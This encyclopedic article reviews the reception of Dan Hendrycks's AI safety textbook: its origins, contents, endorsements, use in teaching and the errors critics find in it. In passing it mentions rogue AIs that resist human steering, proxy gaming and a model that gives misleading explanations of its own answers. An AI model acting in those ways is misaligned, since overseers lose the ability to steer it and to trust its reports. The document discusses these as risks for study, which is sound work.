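# Reception and criticism of Dan Hendrycks's textbook Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society

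## The book, the course and the work they grew from, 2022 to 2024

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is a textbook by Dan Hendrycks about the large-scale harm that advanced AI systems could do and how people might prevent it. The text went online for free in spring 2024, along with a free course. CRC Press, an imprint of Taylor & Francis, published the print edition at the end of that year, with 2025 on the title page. There are few reviews of the book itself, and one relevant forum review is of an earlier course by Hendrycks. It therefore helps to know which parts of the book were new in 2024 and which he had already taught or published.

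Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher with a doctorate from UC Berkeley. His technical work includes GELU, a mathematical function used in many neural networks, including the GPT models, and MMLU, a widely used test of language models. He directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that produced the book's website and runs the course.

### A course for machine learning students

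In 2022 CAIS released Introduction to ML Safety, a course that Hendrycks had spent eight months developing. "ML" stands for machine learning, the building of systems that learn from data. The forum post that launched it, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, called Richard Ngo's existing course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, the best conceptual overview of the field. But no existing material introduced students to experimental safety research or took the form of a university course, with lectures, readings and assignments. Most of it also assumed a reader already open to the idea that AI might threaten human survival, and CAIS wanted to reach machine learning researchers who might not be.

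So the course presupposed some deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), began with a review of it and set programming exercises. It left out any research area that did not yet have an experimental machine learning component. Between an introductory section and a closing one on existential risk came five others:

- hazard analysis, on how accidents happen in other industries
- robustness, on how models behave under abnormal or hostile conditions
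- monitoring, on spotting hazards before they grow
- alignment, on reducing the hazards that arise when models pursue the wrong goals
- systemic safety, on using AI to make the surrounding society better able to cope

The textbook covers much of that list. Chapter 3 has sections on monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety, followed by one on the balance between safety and general capabilities, which had been a lecture near the end of the 2022 course. The three lectures on hazard analysis covered risk decomposition, accident models and "black swans" (extreme events without precedent), all of which are major topics in chapter 4. The textbook does not include the course's programming exercises.

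### The 2023 paper and chapter 1

A year later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), all at CAIS, wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* for a general audience rather than the empirical AI researchers they usually wrote for. In a footnote, they gave this as the reason for its stories, pictures and simplified style. The paper sorts the sources of catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large and sometimes irreversible harm to society, into four categories. The textbook opens with the same four, and Hendrycks links each one to a later chapter, though loosely by his own account.

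| Category | What goes wrong | Kind of cause | Later chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to do mass harm, for instance to design a pathogen | Intentional | Governance |
| AI race | Competition pushes states or companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them | Environmental or structural | Collective Action Problems |
| Organizational risks | Accidents arise from complex systems and from weak safety practice in the groups that build them | Accidental | Safety Engineering |
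| Rogue AIs | A system pursues goals against human interests and people cannot steer it back | Internal | Single-Agent Safety |

The book reuses the 2023 paper's text as well as its scheme. Most of the 48 pages of Chapter 1 match the paper word for word. The sections come in the same order and begin with the same disasters, such as the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. The chapter includes all five of the paper's hypothetical stories and repeats a typing error, saying that an AI learning a boat-racing game "did not not circle the racetrack".

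Hendrycks mostly cut the paper's remedies from chapter 1. In the paper, each of the four main sections ended with a list of suggestions and a short "positive vision" of a world that had dealt with the problem. The paper also had an appendix with answers to twelve common questions, including why people couldn't simply switch off a dangerous AI. Chapter 1 has none of this and only two of the paper's eighteen figures. Hendrycks still promises to end the discussion of malicious use with strategies for mitigating it, but it now ends with a story about an engineered virus. He also still announces "policy suggestions" in the introduction to the AI race, but none follow.

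Some of the missing material appears later in the book. Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended legal liability for AI developers, international coordination, stronger information security and public control of general-purpose AI, and the governance chapter has a section on each of these or something close to it. Chapter 4 has sections named after four of the paper's five principles of safe design. The fifth, loose coupling, has no such section; it means keeping the parts of a system separate enough that one failure doesn't set off others. Someone who reads the whole book gets a good deal of what the paper proposed, but someone who reads only the opening chapter gets a long account of the dangers and a single paragraph of answers, in the conclusion. This is a real weakness because the preface invites readers to choose their chapters.

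The chapter is also slightly more cautious in tone than the paper. The book drops "alarmingly" from the paper's description of enthusiasm for building AI as fast as possible as "alarmingly common" among leading researchers. The paper warned that AIs could surpass human intelligence in nearly all respects relatively soon, and Hendrycks now writes that this is plausible. The AI products discussed are still largely those of early 2023, such as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

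### What the book contains and whom it is for

The textbook has eight chapters in three parts. The first part, "AI and Societal-Scale Risks", contains the overview and a non-mathematical primer on how current AI systems work. "Safety" covers the control of individual AI systems, safety engineering (the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them, in fields such as aviation and nuclear power) and complex systems. "Ethics and Society" covers what goals AI should serve, why companies and countries fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all, and what governments could do.

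The publisher's page for *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists 114 pages for the first part, 166 for the second and 214 for the third. The third part, on ethics, economics, game theory and governance, therefore makes up over two fifths of the book. The 2022 course gave machine ethics and cooperation between AI systems one lecture each. The textbook differs most from its two forerunners in this third part, and judgements of the earlier course apply least to it.

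The publisher recommends the book to upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates on courses in AI safety, ethics or policy. In the preface, Hendrycks addresses a wider audience, writing that readers need no background in AI or philosophy and can follow the main points without the book's few formulas. He concentrates on catastrophic risk and leaves most present-day harms to other writers.

His main claim for the book is about its method. He thinks most people reason about AI risk with conceptual models they have never spelled out, and he wants to "replace these implicit models with explicit, time-tested models" from engineering, economics, biology and other disciplines. In Chapter 4, for example, he discusses the phrase "solving the alignment problem", which some safety researchers use. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The phrase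 implies that risk is a puzzle with one airtight solution, after which the danger is zero. Hendrycks replies that real risks never reach zero, and that nobody describes progress in AI as "solving the intelligence problem". He would rather aim to make catastrophic risk negligible, such as a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century. The 2023 paper had put "negligible" at 0.001%, which is ten times stricter, and neither text shows how its number was derived.

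The website of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* offers the full text to read online and links to the print edition and an audiobook on Spotify (Hendrycks, 2024). It also has videos, slides, quizzes, discussion questions and appendices that did not fit in the printed volume. The publisher's edition is also open access, under a licence that lets anyone share it but rules out commercial use and altered versions.

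### One framework in detail: the disaster risk equation

Safety engineers often define the risk from a hazard as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. A volcano that is about to erupt in an empty region poses little risk, and so does a dormant one beside a city. In chapter 4 Hendrycks extends this to a "disaster risk equation" with two more factors:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

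Here h is a hazardous event, P(h) is its probability, and Σ means adding the products for all such events. He explains the terms using the example of a slippery floor.

- **Exposure** is how much contact people have with the hazard: how many cross the floor, and how long it stays wet.
- **Probability** is the chance that contact leads to an accident. It depends on how slippery the floor is, and it already assumes that somebody is walking on it.
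- **Severity** is how harmful the hazard is in itself. Marble is worse than carpet.
- **Vulnerability** is how easily the people concerned come to harm, which for a fall depends on things like age and bone density.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the book, shows how the equation works. Suppose 200 people a day cross a wet marble floor in a shop, and one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fall. A fall injures an average adult for ten days, but most of the customers are elderly and take twice as long to recover. The risk is 200 × 0.001 × 10 × 2, or four days of injury for every day the shop is open. Drying the floor in half the time would halve the exposure and reduce the risk to two days. A rubber mat that halved the severity would have the same effect, and doing both would reduce the risk to one day. Closing the aisle would reduce both the exposure and the risk to zero, no matter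 how severe a fall would be. If the shop also has a loose stair that causes two days of injury per day, the total risk before any of these changes is six days.

Nobody has numbers like these for AI. Hendrycks says that the equation is not meant to be mathematically rigorous and that many risks are hard to calculate. It works more like a checklist, since each factor can be reduced by a different kind of precaution. He applies it to proxy gaming, in which an AI system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while failing at the goal itself. Developers can reduce exposure by watching for odd behaviour and catching it early. They can reduce the hazard, his term for probability and severity together, by limiting the system's power, and reduce vulnerability by choosing better stand-ins or depending less on the system.

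The factors fit AI less closely than they fit the example of the floor, where vulnerability belonged to the person who might fall. When Hendrycks matches the factors to fields of AI research, he pairs vulnerability with robustness. The vulnerable party is then the AI system, which an attacker might trick, rather than the people the system might harm. The pairing probably goes back to the 2022 course, which already split risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability and described monitoring as a way to reduce exposure. The factors still work as a prompt to look for several kinds of defence, but an equation for AI risk would need a clearer account of who or what is at risk.

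Hendrycks acknowledges the limits of some of the other tools he borrows. One is the Swiss cheese model, which pictures each safety measure as a slice with holes in it, so that an accident needs a path through every slice. Chapter 4 teaches the model, then reports that safety engineers largely consider it and similar models too simple because they treat an accident as a chain of failures. But NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 with every part working as designed. Sensors registered the unfolding of the legs as a landing, and the software shut off the thrusters too soon. Chapter 1, which kept the paper's wording, presents the model as an example of good practice without mentioning this criticism.

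### The 2024 course

The Center for AI Safety announced the book and its course together in a launch post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. According to the post, the first round would run online from July to October 2024, with applications due by 31 May. Participants would spend nine weeks in small, facilitated discussion groups, preparing with readings and lecture videos, then four weeks on a personal project, such as a short research exercise on a topic of their choice. The course was free and took about five hours a week, so that people could fit it around a job or a degree. If the project took the same time each week, the whole course would take about 65 hours.

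The Center for AI Safety's 2024 course required no technical background. It was for students and professionals who wanted to understand AI safety or find out how they might contribute, through research or another career, and participants met to discuss the textbook. The center's 2022 students had needed to know deep learning before they started, and they wrote code to detect hidden malicious behaviour in neural networks.

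## Endorsements, forum response and use in teaching, 2024 to 2026

Few people outside the Center for AI Safety have written about the textbook at any length. No academic journal appears to have reviewed it, and no one appears to have posted a full-length review on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers and their followers discuss new work. Most of the evidence about its reception is indirect and comes from the endorsements in the book itself, brief mentions online, and the choices of people who teach the subject.

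### The printed endorsements

The opening page of Hendrycks's book has praise from three computer scientists. One of them, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, calls it an important resource for anyone who wants to understand and reduce the risks of increasingly powerful AI. He praises its accessible introduction to the technical problems and its "clear-eyed account of the coordination problems" societies must solve. Another, David Krueger of the University of Cambridge, recommends it in one sentence as a "must-read" for anyone who wants to understand "the full complexities of AI risk".

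Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, calls the book the most comprehensive exposition of the case that AI raises catastrophic risks, and of what to do about them. He adds that it is worth reading even for people who "disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments", if only because it covers both the technical and the social side of the field. He doesn't identify those arguments or say whether he disagrees with them. He praises the book's range, which a reader can value without accepting its conclusions. He also treats the book as the case for a position, whereas Hendrycks presents it in the preface mainly as a set of frameworks for thinking about risk.

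Endorsements like these are weak evidence of how readers received a book, because the author or publisher chooses whom to ask, usually before publication, and prints only the answers that will help sales. The three quotations show that respected researchers were willing to endorse the book, but not how many others would have refused. All three endorsers praise its breadth, but none mentions safety engineering, complex systems or ethics, whose chapters take up about 180 of the book's 494 pages.

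### Announcements and mentions online

Around the end of May 2024, the Center for AI Safety announced the book in issue 36 of its AI Safety Newsletter, which it posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The book was the third item, after voluntary safety promises by AI companies and a US Senate plan for AI policy. The item included a short notice about the book and the course, followed by four paragraphs on chapter 1, one for each category of risk. The center said that summaries of other themes would follow in the coming weeks.

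The LessWrong copy has no comments, probably in part because of the format. The issue's title begins "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient", and that topic gave readers more to argue about than the book summary did, since the center was telling the AI safety movement to stop spending most of its political energy on companies' voluntary policies. Chapter 1 was also the part of the book forum readers were most likely to know already, because most of the chapter's text had appeared in the 2023 paper. The summary did not mention that the book had chapters on ethics and complex systems.

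The book also appears on the EA Forum in a list of AI safety books by AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles. The list starts with introductions that assume no prior knowledge, such as Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. The textbook comes later, alongside Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, among books for people "who want to get into the weeds" and have a lot more time to read. Hendrycks might disagree with this placement because he promises that readers need no background, though an accessible book can still take weeks to read. The list's writers describe the textbook's contents without giving an opinion of it, but they do assess the other two books. They think Bostrom's arguments are still influential but note that his book predates large language models, and they find Yudkowsky's material on AI somewhat dated but still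 valuable.

Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, mentioned the course twice. Scene Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*, an entry in an online index to the blog, reproduces both passages. In spring 2024 he told readers not to be fooled by the title "virtual course", since this one had group sessions and graded projects. In January 2025 he gave the next application deadline and added that people could also download the textbook. He had seen "a decent number of people get involved in the field" by starting with courses of this kind. He thought such a course doesn't fully prepare anyone but teaches people enough to know where to go next. Alexander follows the field closely, but he was recommending introductory courses in general and did not compare this one or its textbook with any other.

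The center also approached academics directly through Connor Smith, a program manager, who recommended the book to a mailing list on AI and social choice (the study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision). In *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (2025), he cited the endorsements by Bengio and Barak and offered lecture slides to teachers. The thread's web page shows 15 views, which may not include members who read the list by email. In the only reply, Nathan Lambert wrote "If we're sharing free books" and recommended his own book on training language models with human feedback.

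That summer Barak asked LessWrong what he should cover in a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard. In *Call for suggestions* (2025), he hoped to cover topics including malfunction, misuse, arms races and loss of control, lessons from aviation safety and nuclear arms control, and some policy. Hendrycks's book covers much of this material. Commenters suggested dozens of papers, along with existing courses at Princeton, Toronto and Stanford. Neither they nor Barak mentioned the textbook.

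This is better evidence than the lack of comments under the newsletter, because people were answering a request for teaching materials. But Barak wanted about 80% of the course to be technical, and several replies came from researchers recommending work in their own specialties, so a book for beginners was not an obvious answer. The thread suggests that the textbook was not a standard reference among specialists a year after its release, but it isn't evidence of what they thought of it.

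### University courses

No for-credit university course from 2025 or 2026 has been found in which a teacher with no tie to Hendrycks made the book the required text. Such a course would be the best evidence of the textbook's acceptance. Some may well exist, since many universities don't post their syllabuses publicly online, but several AI safety courses with public pages rely on other material.

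Barak endorsed the book but did not include it in the readings for the course he went on to teach, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), which listed research papers, essays and technical reports. This need not mean that he had changed his mind, because he had said on LessWrong that he could not work from other people's teaching materials and tended to write his own textbook. Groups of his students also presented an experiment at each lecture, and students needed to be comfortable with proofs, probability and Python programming, whereas Hendrycks wrote his primer on AI for people with none of that training.

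Henderson (2025) organised *COS 598A*, an advanced seminar at Princeton, around debates on research papers. One student presented a paper, two defended it in the role of reviewers who wanted it accepted, and two attacked it. Critics who found the experiments unconvincing had to say which ones were missing. The suggested readings include three papers by Hendrycks and colleagues on human values and ethical behaviour in AI systems, but not the textbook. The textbook would have suited the format badly, because a chapter that surveys a field gives the two sides no experiment to debate.

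Stanford (2025) took a similar approach in CS120, a course on the technical side of AI safety. The instructors told students that the course "builds mainly on technical AI research papers" and pointed them to advice on reading them. They also based part of the grade on a final project, which could be anything from an experiment to policy recommendations.

All three courses were mainly for people with a background in computing, but the publisher wants a wider market. An introductory course is a fairer test of whether the book is used there. *Lectures* (Freire, 2026) describes a data science course at Emory University that ran from the history of AI through prompting, bias and deepfakes to a single session on long-term safety and alignment. For that session, Freire recommended research surveys, a TED talk by Stuart Russell and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. He also linked to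 the Center for AI Safety and noted that its website had a lot of resources, but he did not name the textbook. A 500-page book is a lot to recommend for one lecture, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because he recommended Christian's book.

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), a wider survey of how universities and other organisations teach AI safety, mentions neither the textbook nor the center's course. It describes offerings at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Its main example from outside the universities is BlueDot Impact, the organisation behind the AI Safety Fundamentals courses. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen call their survey illustrative rather than exhaustive, but the omission may still be significant because their own teaching was not very different from what Hendrycks had in mind.

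But it was fairly close. Tan and colleagues taught a seven-week course to 35 students with mixed backgrounds at a Japanese science and engineering university. The course had group discussions and a final project but no programming labs. They first taught it in 2024, when the book was new and may have come out too late to influence them. They were still consulting course pages for the survey in August 2025, when the book had been free online for more than a year.

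### BlueDot Impact and student groups

BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals has long been the usual choice of student AI safety groups, and its governance course came with recordings of the readings. On 1 May 2024, BlueDot Impact (2024) published a recording of section 1.5 of the textbook, on rogue AI, and presented the section as a "deep dive" into an article by the center that students had encountered in the third session.

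BlueDot, the best-known provider of AI safety courses, recognised the book quickly, assigning section 1.5 in the same spring that the text went online. The section is about 11 pages long, roughly 2% of the book, and reuses material from a 2023 paper. The article from the third session summarises the same paper, so BlueDot's students got a short version of it followed by a longer extract. The assignment shows that BlueDot found the Center for AI Safety's account of rogue AI useful for teaching, and it might have found it useful even if the textbook had never appeared.

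The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG), a student group in the Netherlands, switched to the center's course for the academic year 2024–25. It had run AI Safety Fundamentals for two years, with more than 40 participants ranging from undergraduates to doctoral students. According to AISIG's *Introducing a brand-new course*, the organisers wanted to go beyond the problem of controlling AI systems and cover malicious use, accidents during development, and "enfeeblement", in which people depend on AI so much that they lose the ability to manage without it.

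The organisers adapted the center's format by splitting participants into two tracks, since most had either a technical or a legal background. The technical track had extra sessions on complex systems, attacks that trick AI models, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. The governance track spent more time on case studies of regulation and law. Both required two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion a week, followed by a project.

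Of the known cases, this one is the best evidence of the book's appeal, because the organisers had taught the main alternative, knew what it left out, and chose the newer course for the breadth Hendrycks had set out to offer. The two tracks suggest that this breadth was also a problem, since the organisers wanted each kind of student to go deeper into some topics than a common course would allow. However, AISIG gave its reasons while recruiting, before it had taught the new course, so it could not yet say how well the course worked. The group also runs its courses independently and states that they have no affiliation with the University of Groningen, so its choice does not show that a university adopted the book.

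Student groups in general did not follow Groningen's lead. Two years after the book came out, MIT AI Alignment was still running an eight-week reading group under the old name. Its curriculum, set out in *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with trends in AI capabilities and two classic forms of misalignment: giving a system the wrong goal, and having it learn a different goal from the one it was given. It then covers technical safety methods and policy. Participants do no work outside the weekly meetings, so a textbook of this size would be hard to use.

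### The center's own courses

Most of the people known to have studied the whole book did so in a course run by the center that produced it. Smith told his mailing list on 27 June 2025 that the center had used the book to teach more than 500 students online. At least three rounds of the course had started by then, the latest just four days earlier. If there were no others, each round had about 170 to 250 students on average, depending on whether Smith counted the newest one. He didn't say how many finished. The total is modest evidence of the book's reception, since the center assigned its own book, but several hundred people were willing to spend about five hours a week on a course that gave them no university credit.

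The center continued to look for students among academics. Anders Edson, a member of its staff, wrote to the mailing list of the European Political Science Association about the round from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026, the latest one known (Edson, 2025, *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*). Edson argued that military and economic uses of AI could upset the balance of power between states, and that political scientists had the expertise to help. Edson had sent the list a similar message about the summer round, which ran from 23 June to 14 September 2025. Both messages invited scholars to take the course but did not ask them to assign the book to their own students. Smith's offer of slides was the more direct attempt to get the book into universities.

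Some of the students' work is public, and the AISES course website lists the best personal projects from the spring and summer rounds of 2025. Alexander Golubski wrote about whether China might centralise its computing power by 2030, and Joseph Chiarenzelli wrote about how company insiders could help keep AI safe. Nate Sharpe received an honourable mention for a project on AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) called "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" Among the more technical projects, Sachit Malik designed a way to detect attacks that hijack groups of cooperating AI agents, and Marshall Jiang studied how a mathematical optimisation method holds up under attack.

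The mix fits the book's stated aim of serving people from many fields. The book's contribution to the technical projects is less clear, since it has no programming exercises and those students probably already had the skills they needed. The center also picked the winners, so the list is weak evidence of what a typical participant produced.

Hendrycks also offers a free Coursera course, Introduction to AI Safety, which he describes as an abridged and updated version of the textbook. Its three modules cover what AI can do today and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governing AI. The update is welcome because many of the book's examples date from early 2023.

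The Coursera course abridges the textbook and has no separate modules on safety engineering, complex systems or ethics, which the three endorsers also did not mention. Those chapters contain much of what the textbook added to the 2023 paper, so someone who takes only the course will probably learn something closer to the paper than to the book. The book's website gives no enrolment figure for the course.

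## Breadth, depth and the focus on catastrophe

The nearest thing to independent reviews of the textbook is on Goodreads, a website where members rate and discuss books. By May 2026, 25 members had given it an average rating of 3.8 out of 5. Three gave it five stars, fifteen gave it four, six gave it three and one gave it two. These ratings are mildly favourable, but they come from a very small group of people who chose to rate the book. Five more one-star ratings would lower the average to 3.3. Hundreds of people have taken the center's own courses, so most people who know the book well have probably not rated it.

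Four members gave their reasons in 2025. Rose Seidl thought the ideas were very important but "extremely high-level", and wrote that readers don't get a good sense of what to do about the problems. Andre, who listened to the audiobook, would have given it five stars if it had spent less time on traditional cybersecurity and fault tolerance (keeping a system working when some of its parts fail). Rhea had seen most of the arguments before but saw some value in collecting them for newcomers. The book pushed Rhea closer to scepticism about AI safety, though Rhea had also heard unflattering things about Hendrycks and admitted that they might be biased. The fourth member called it a good current reference book that would need updating.

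Professional reviews would carry more weight, but even the "Critics Review" of Hendrycks's book on The Nile, a New Zealand online bookseller, is only an endorsement from Bengio.

### Where the pages go

Seidl wanted more substance and Andre wanted a shorter book, but page counts from the table of contents suggest that they had noticed the same thing. The eight chapters fill about 492 pages, and more than half of those pages are in chapters that mainly teach ideas from older disciplines: safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and economics, and game theory.

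| Part of the book | Pages (approximate) | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering, all of chapter 4 | 62 | 13% |
| Game theory | 34 | 7% |
| The Prisoner's Dilemma, within game theory | 23 | 5% |
| Alignment | 19 | 4% |
| Fairness | 11 | 2% |
| Approaches to transparency | 5 | 1% |
| Techniques to control AI systems, within alignment | 2 | 0.4% |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a puzzle in which two parties each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. The book gives it more space than the whole topic of alignment, and more than ten times as much as techniques for controlling AI systems. Seidl's "extremely high-level" is too sweeping, because the book covers several frameworks in depth, but it covers the methods that researchers now use to make AI systems safer very briefly. Andre was right about fault tolerance, which is a large part of chapter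 4, but less so about cybersecurity. The section on information security is only about two pages long, and the other passages on the subject are short.

### Five pages on transparency

Transparency research studies what happens inside AI models. Hendrycks's coverage of it is strongest when he warns against bad explanations. He describes a language model that researchers trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (a). When they asked it to explain its answers to questions where (a) was wrong, it produced plausible arguments for (a) and left out the real reason, which was its training. He also warns firmly about saliency maps, images that supposedly highlight the parts of a picture a model relied on. Many of these maps look much the same for a random, untrained model, so they can't reveal how a trained one works. A student who has read these pages could ask what evidence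 supports a model's account of its own reasoning.

The same student could not carry out any of the methods. The main example for mechanistic interpretability is a language model that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Hendrycks writes that the model applies a simple algorithm to the names earlier in the sentence, but the sentence he quotes doesn't contain Mary's name, and he never spells out the algorithm in his prose. He could have done so in one more line. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model in effect lists the names so far, drops any that occurs twice and answers with the one that remains.

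He also treats the methods unequally. He promises to note the shortcomings of the approaches he covers, but he spends a paragraph on those of mechanistic interpretability and mentions none for representation engineering, which he helped to develop. Representation engineering compares a model's internal activity under contrasting instructions, such as to be honest or to be dishonest, and looks for patterns that could reveal deception.

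### Twenty-seven pages on governance

The long passage on companies, national governments, international agreements and computing power gives a student more to work with. For international agreements, Hendrycks sets out four questions about any dangerous technology:

- Can defence keep up with attack?
- Can countries check that others are keeping an agreement?
- Would a single breach be catastrophic?
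- Can a few countries control production?

A student could apply these ideas to a real proposal, such as a treaty that limits the computing power used to train an AI system. If one system over the limit could cause a catastrophe, the treaty can't include the escape clauses that often persuade states to sign. If most systems over the limit would do little immediate harm, governments can watch for breaches and punish them afterwards.

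Hendrycks also explains the limits of each tool. Legal liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but a company whose AI helped someone start a pandemic that killed one person in 100 could pay only a small part of the damages. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers could pay.

Nearly all of this passage is about what to do, so it answers part of Seidl's complaint, but most of it is a list of options. Hendrycks concludes that governments may need to combine many of them, but doesn't say which ones a government with little money or political support should try first. Where he does state a preference, the argument is thin. For military AI he offers three options: agreements against proliferation, mutual inspection, and a monopoly over the largest computing projects. He thinks a monopoly with the right mission would be a much easier route to safe AI than the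 other two. He doesn't weigh the danger of concentrating so much power, although chapter 1 has a section on it.

One of the book's practical suggestions would mislead a student who tried to use it. Hendrycks proposes that regulators give extra scrutiny to new models above a threshold in FLOP/s, the number of calculations a computer can do per second. But the total calculations used to train a model depend on how long the computer runs as well as how fast it is. A developer who trains for ten months does ten times as many calculations as one who trains for one month on an identical computer, though both have the same FLOP/s. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by counting the total number of calculations in training.

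### Errors in the text

Seidl also mentioned many typos in the online version. The printed text has some too, including a raw citation code, "ho2023international", in the last list of recommended reading. The index is less reliable than it should be in a reference book, because its page numbers become inaccurate in the later chapters. For example, it lists immigration policy on page 478, but the passage is on page 475.

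The primer on AI contains a more serious mistake. Hendrycks writes that doubling a model's parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training, might cut its loss (a measure of its error) to a quarter or an eighth. On the next page he gives an equation from research on Chinchilla, a language model built by DeepMind:

Loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Doubling N shrinks only the first term, by about a fifth. For Chinchilla itself, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the total loss would fall by about 1%. Readers who skip the formula, as the preface allows, will greatly overestimate how much a bigger model improves results.

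### The book as a starting point

Hendrycks has a reasonable answer to the charge of shallowness. In the preface he calls the book a "starting point" from which others can build their own picture of the risks, not a definitive guide. He chose frameworks that had already proved useful elsewhere so that readers could adapt as AI changed. By that standard, 34 pages on game theory may be more useful than the same space given to techniques that researchers could abandon in two years.

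The answer is weaker for readers who want to do technical work, because they need to know what people have already tried. The Groningen student group chose the center's course for its breadth but still added sessions on interpretability for its technical students. The answer also does not address the errors, which matter more in a reader's first book on the subject than in a later one.

### Present harms

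None of the four Goodreads reviewers objected to the focus on catastrophe. Critics often object to this focus in AI safety in general, though, and the words "Ethics, and Society" in the title leave the book open to the same criticism.

In the preface, Hendrycks lists present harms that the book mostly leaves out, including harmful malfunctions, misinformation, privacy breaches, reduced social connection and environmental damage. He says others have already addressed them well, citing Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* and a survey of the risks of language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. He prefers to cover new and large-scale threats for which societies are unprepared. Accordingly, the index has no main entry for privacy or misinformation.

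Bias is not on the list of omissions, and it gets a proper treatment in chapter 6. Hendrycks explains, for example, why deleting gender from the data often fails to make a system fair. Developers tried this with an algorithm that matched donated organs to patients, but women remained at a disadvantage because body size and blood chemistry still hinted at their sex. He then defines three measures of fairness:

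- **Statistical parity** means that each group gets positive decisions at the same rate.
- **Equalized odds** means that each group has the same rates of false positives and false negatives.
- **Calibration** means that predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% do default on their loans.

He reports a theorem that no system can meet all three measures unless the groups have equal underlying rates or its predictions are perfect. The second exception is misleading, because perfect prediction reconciles only two of the measures. Suppose that 30 of 100 loan applicants in one group would default, and 10 of 100 in another. A perfect system rejects exactly those people. It makes no errors in either group and its predictions match the outcomes, but it approves 70% of one group and 90% of the other, so it fails statistical parity.

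Economic inequality gets about four pages. The sections on wellbeing, happiness and preferences are longer, but they mostly concern what goals AI should serve, not the harm it does now. Fairness and inequality together take up about 15 pages, or 3% of the book. Hendrycks does cover present harms, but too briefly for a course on AI ethics, which is one of the uses the publisher recommends.

### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

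Whether 3% is too little depends partly on a wider dispute about the field as a whole, not this textbook. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the main complaint from the ethics side as the "distraction argument". According to this argument, focusing on unlikely but enormous disasters draws money, talent and attention away from harms that people suffer today, especially in marginalised communities, and makes justice for them wait until researchers have dealt with speculative risks.

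Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that more than four in five collaborations stayed within one field, and that fewer than one paper in ten combined the two. They sorted the papers by counting keywords, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in vocabulary.

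Häggström (2024), who says his heart lies with AI safety, responds to the distraction argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The argument depends on a fixed supply of attention, but worry about catastrophe might make people take all the effects of AI more seriously. He cites a study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after two famous open letters about extreme risks. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich, in which people gave more support to work on AI ethics if they had first encountered concerns about AI safety. Häggström accepts that neither result is conclusive, since much else happened in AI in 2023. He thinks the deeper question is whether AI could destroy humanity. If it could, he argues, silencing the people who work on that risk would be a grave mistake, and he thinks critics who dismiss the risk rarely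 explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

Hendrycks's point about attention may hold for public debate, but it doesn't apply to a textbook, which has a fixed number of pages. He could have used the pages on the Prisoner's Dilemma to cover privacy. He therefore has to rely on the claim that other authors cover present harms well. That is fair if students also read those authors, but less so if they take only one course.

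Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would reject this division of labour. They argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a war. Their reasons are partly practical, because a field's boundaries influence what researchers read, which projects get money and which experts governments consult. A narrow definition can therefore deprive useful work of support. As an example of the narrow view, they quote an earlier paper by Hendrycks and others that defined the field with an emphasis on long-term risks.

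Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophy and governance proposals. This objection doesn't apply to the textbook, which borrows heavily from safety engineering but gives far more space to ethics, cooperation and governance. Their argument about boundaries applies much better, because someone who first learns the subject from this book could easily conclude that privacy and misinformation belong to another field.

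### What has aged

Hendrycks last revised the book's free preprint on 15 November 2024, and it soon needed updating, as the Goodreads reader had expected. In the governance chapter, he describes OpenAI as a limited partnership that caps its investors' returns and passes anything above the cap to a nonprofit. He suggests a capped-profit structure as one way for AI companies to respond to growing risks. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap, so the example now works better as a warning that a company can undo a safeguard it has imposed on itself.

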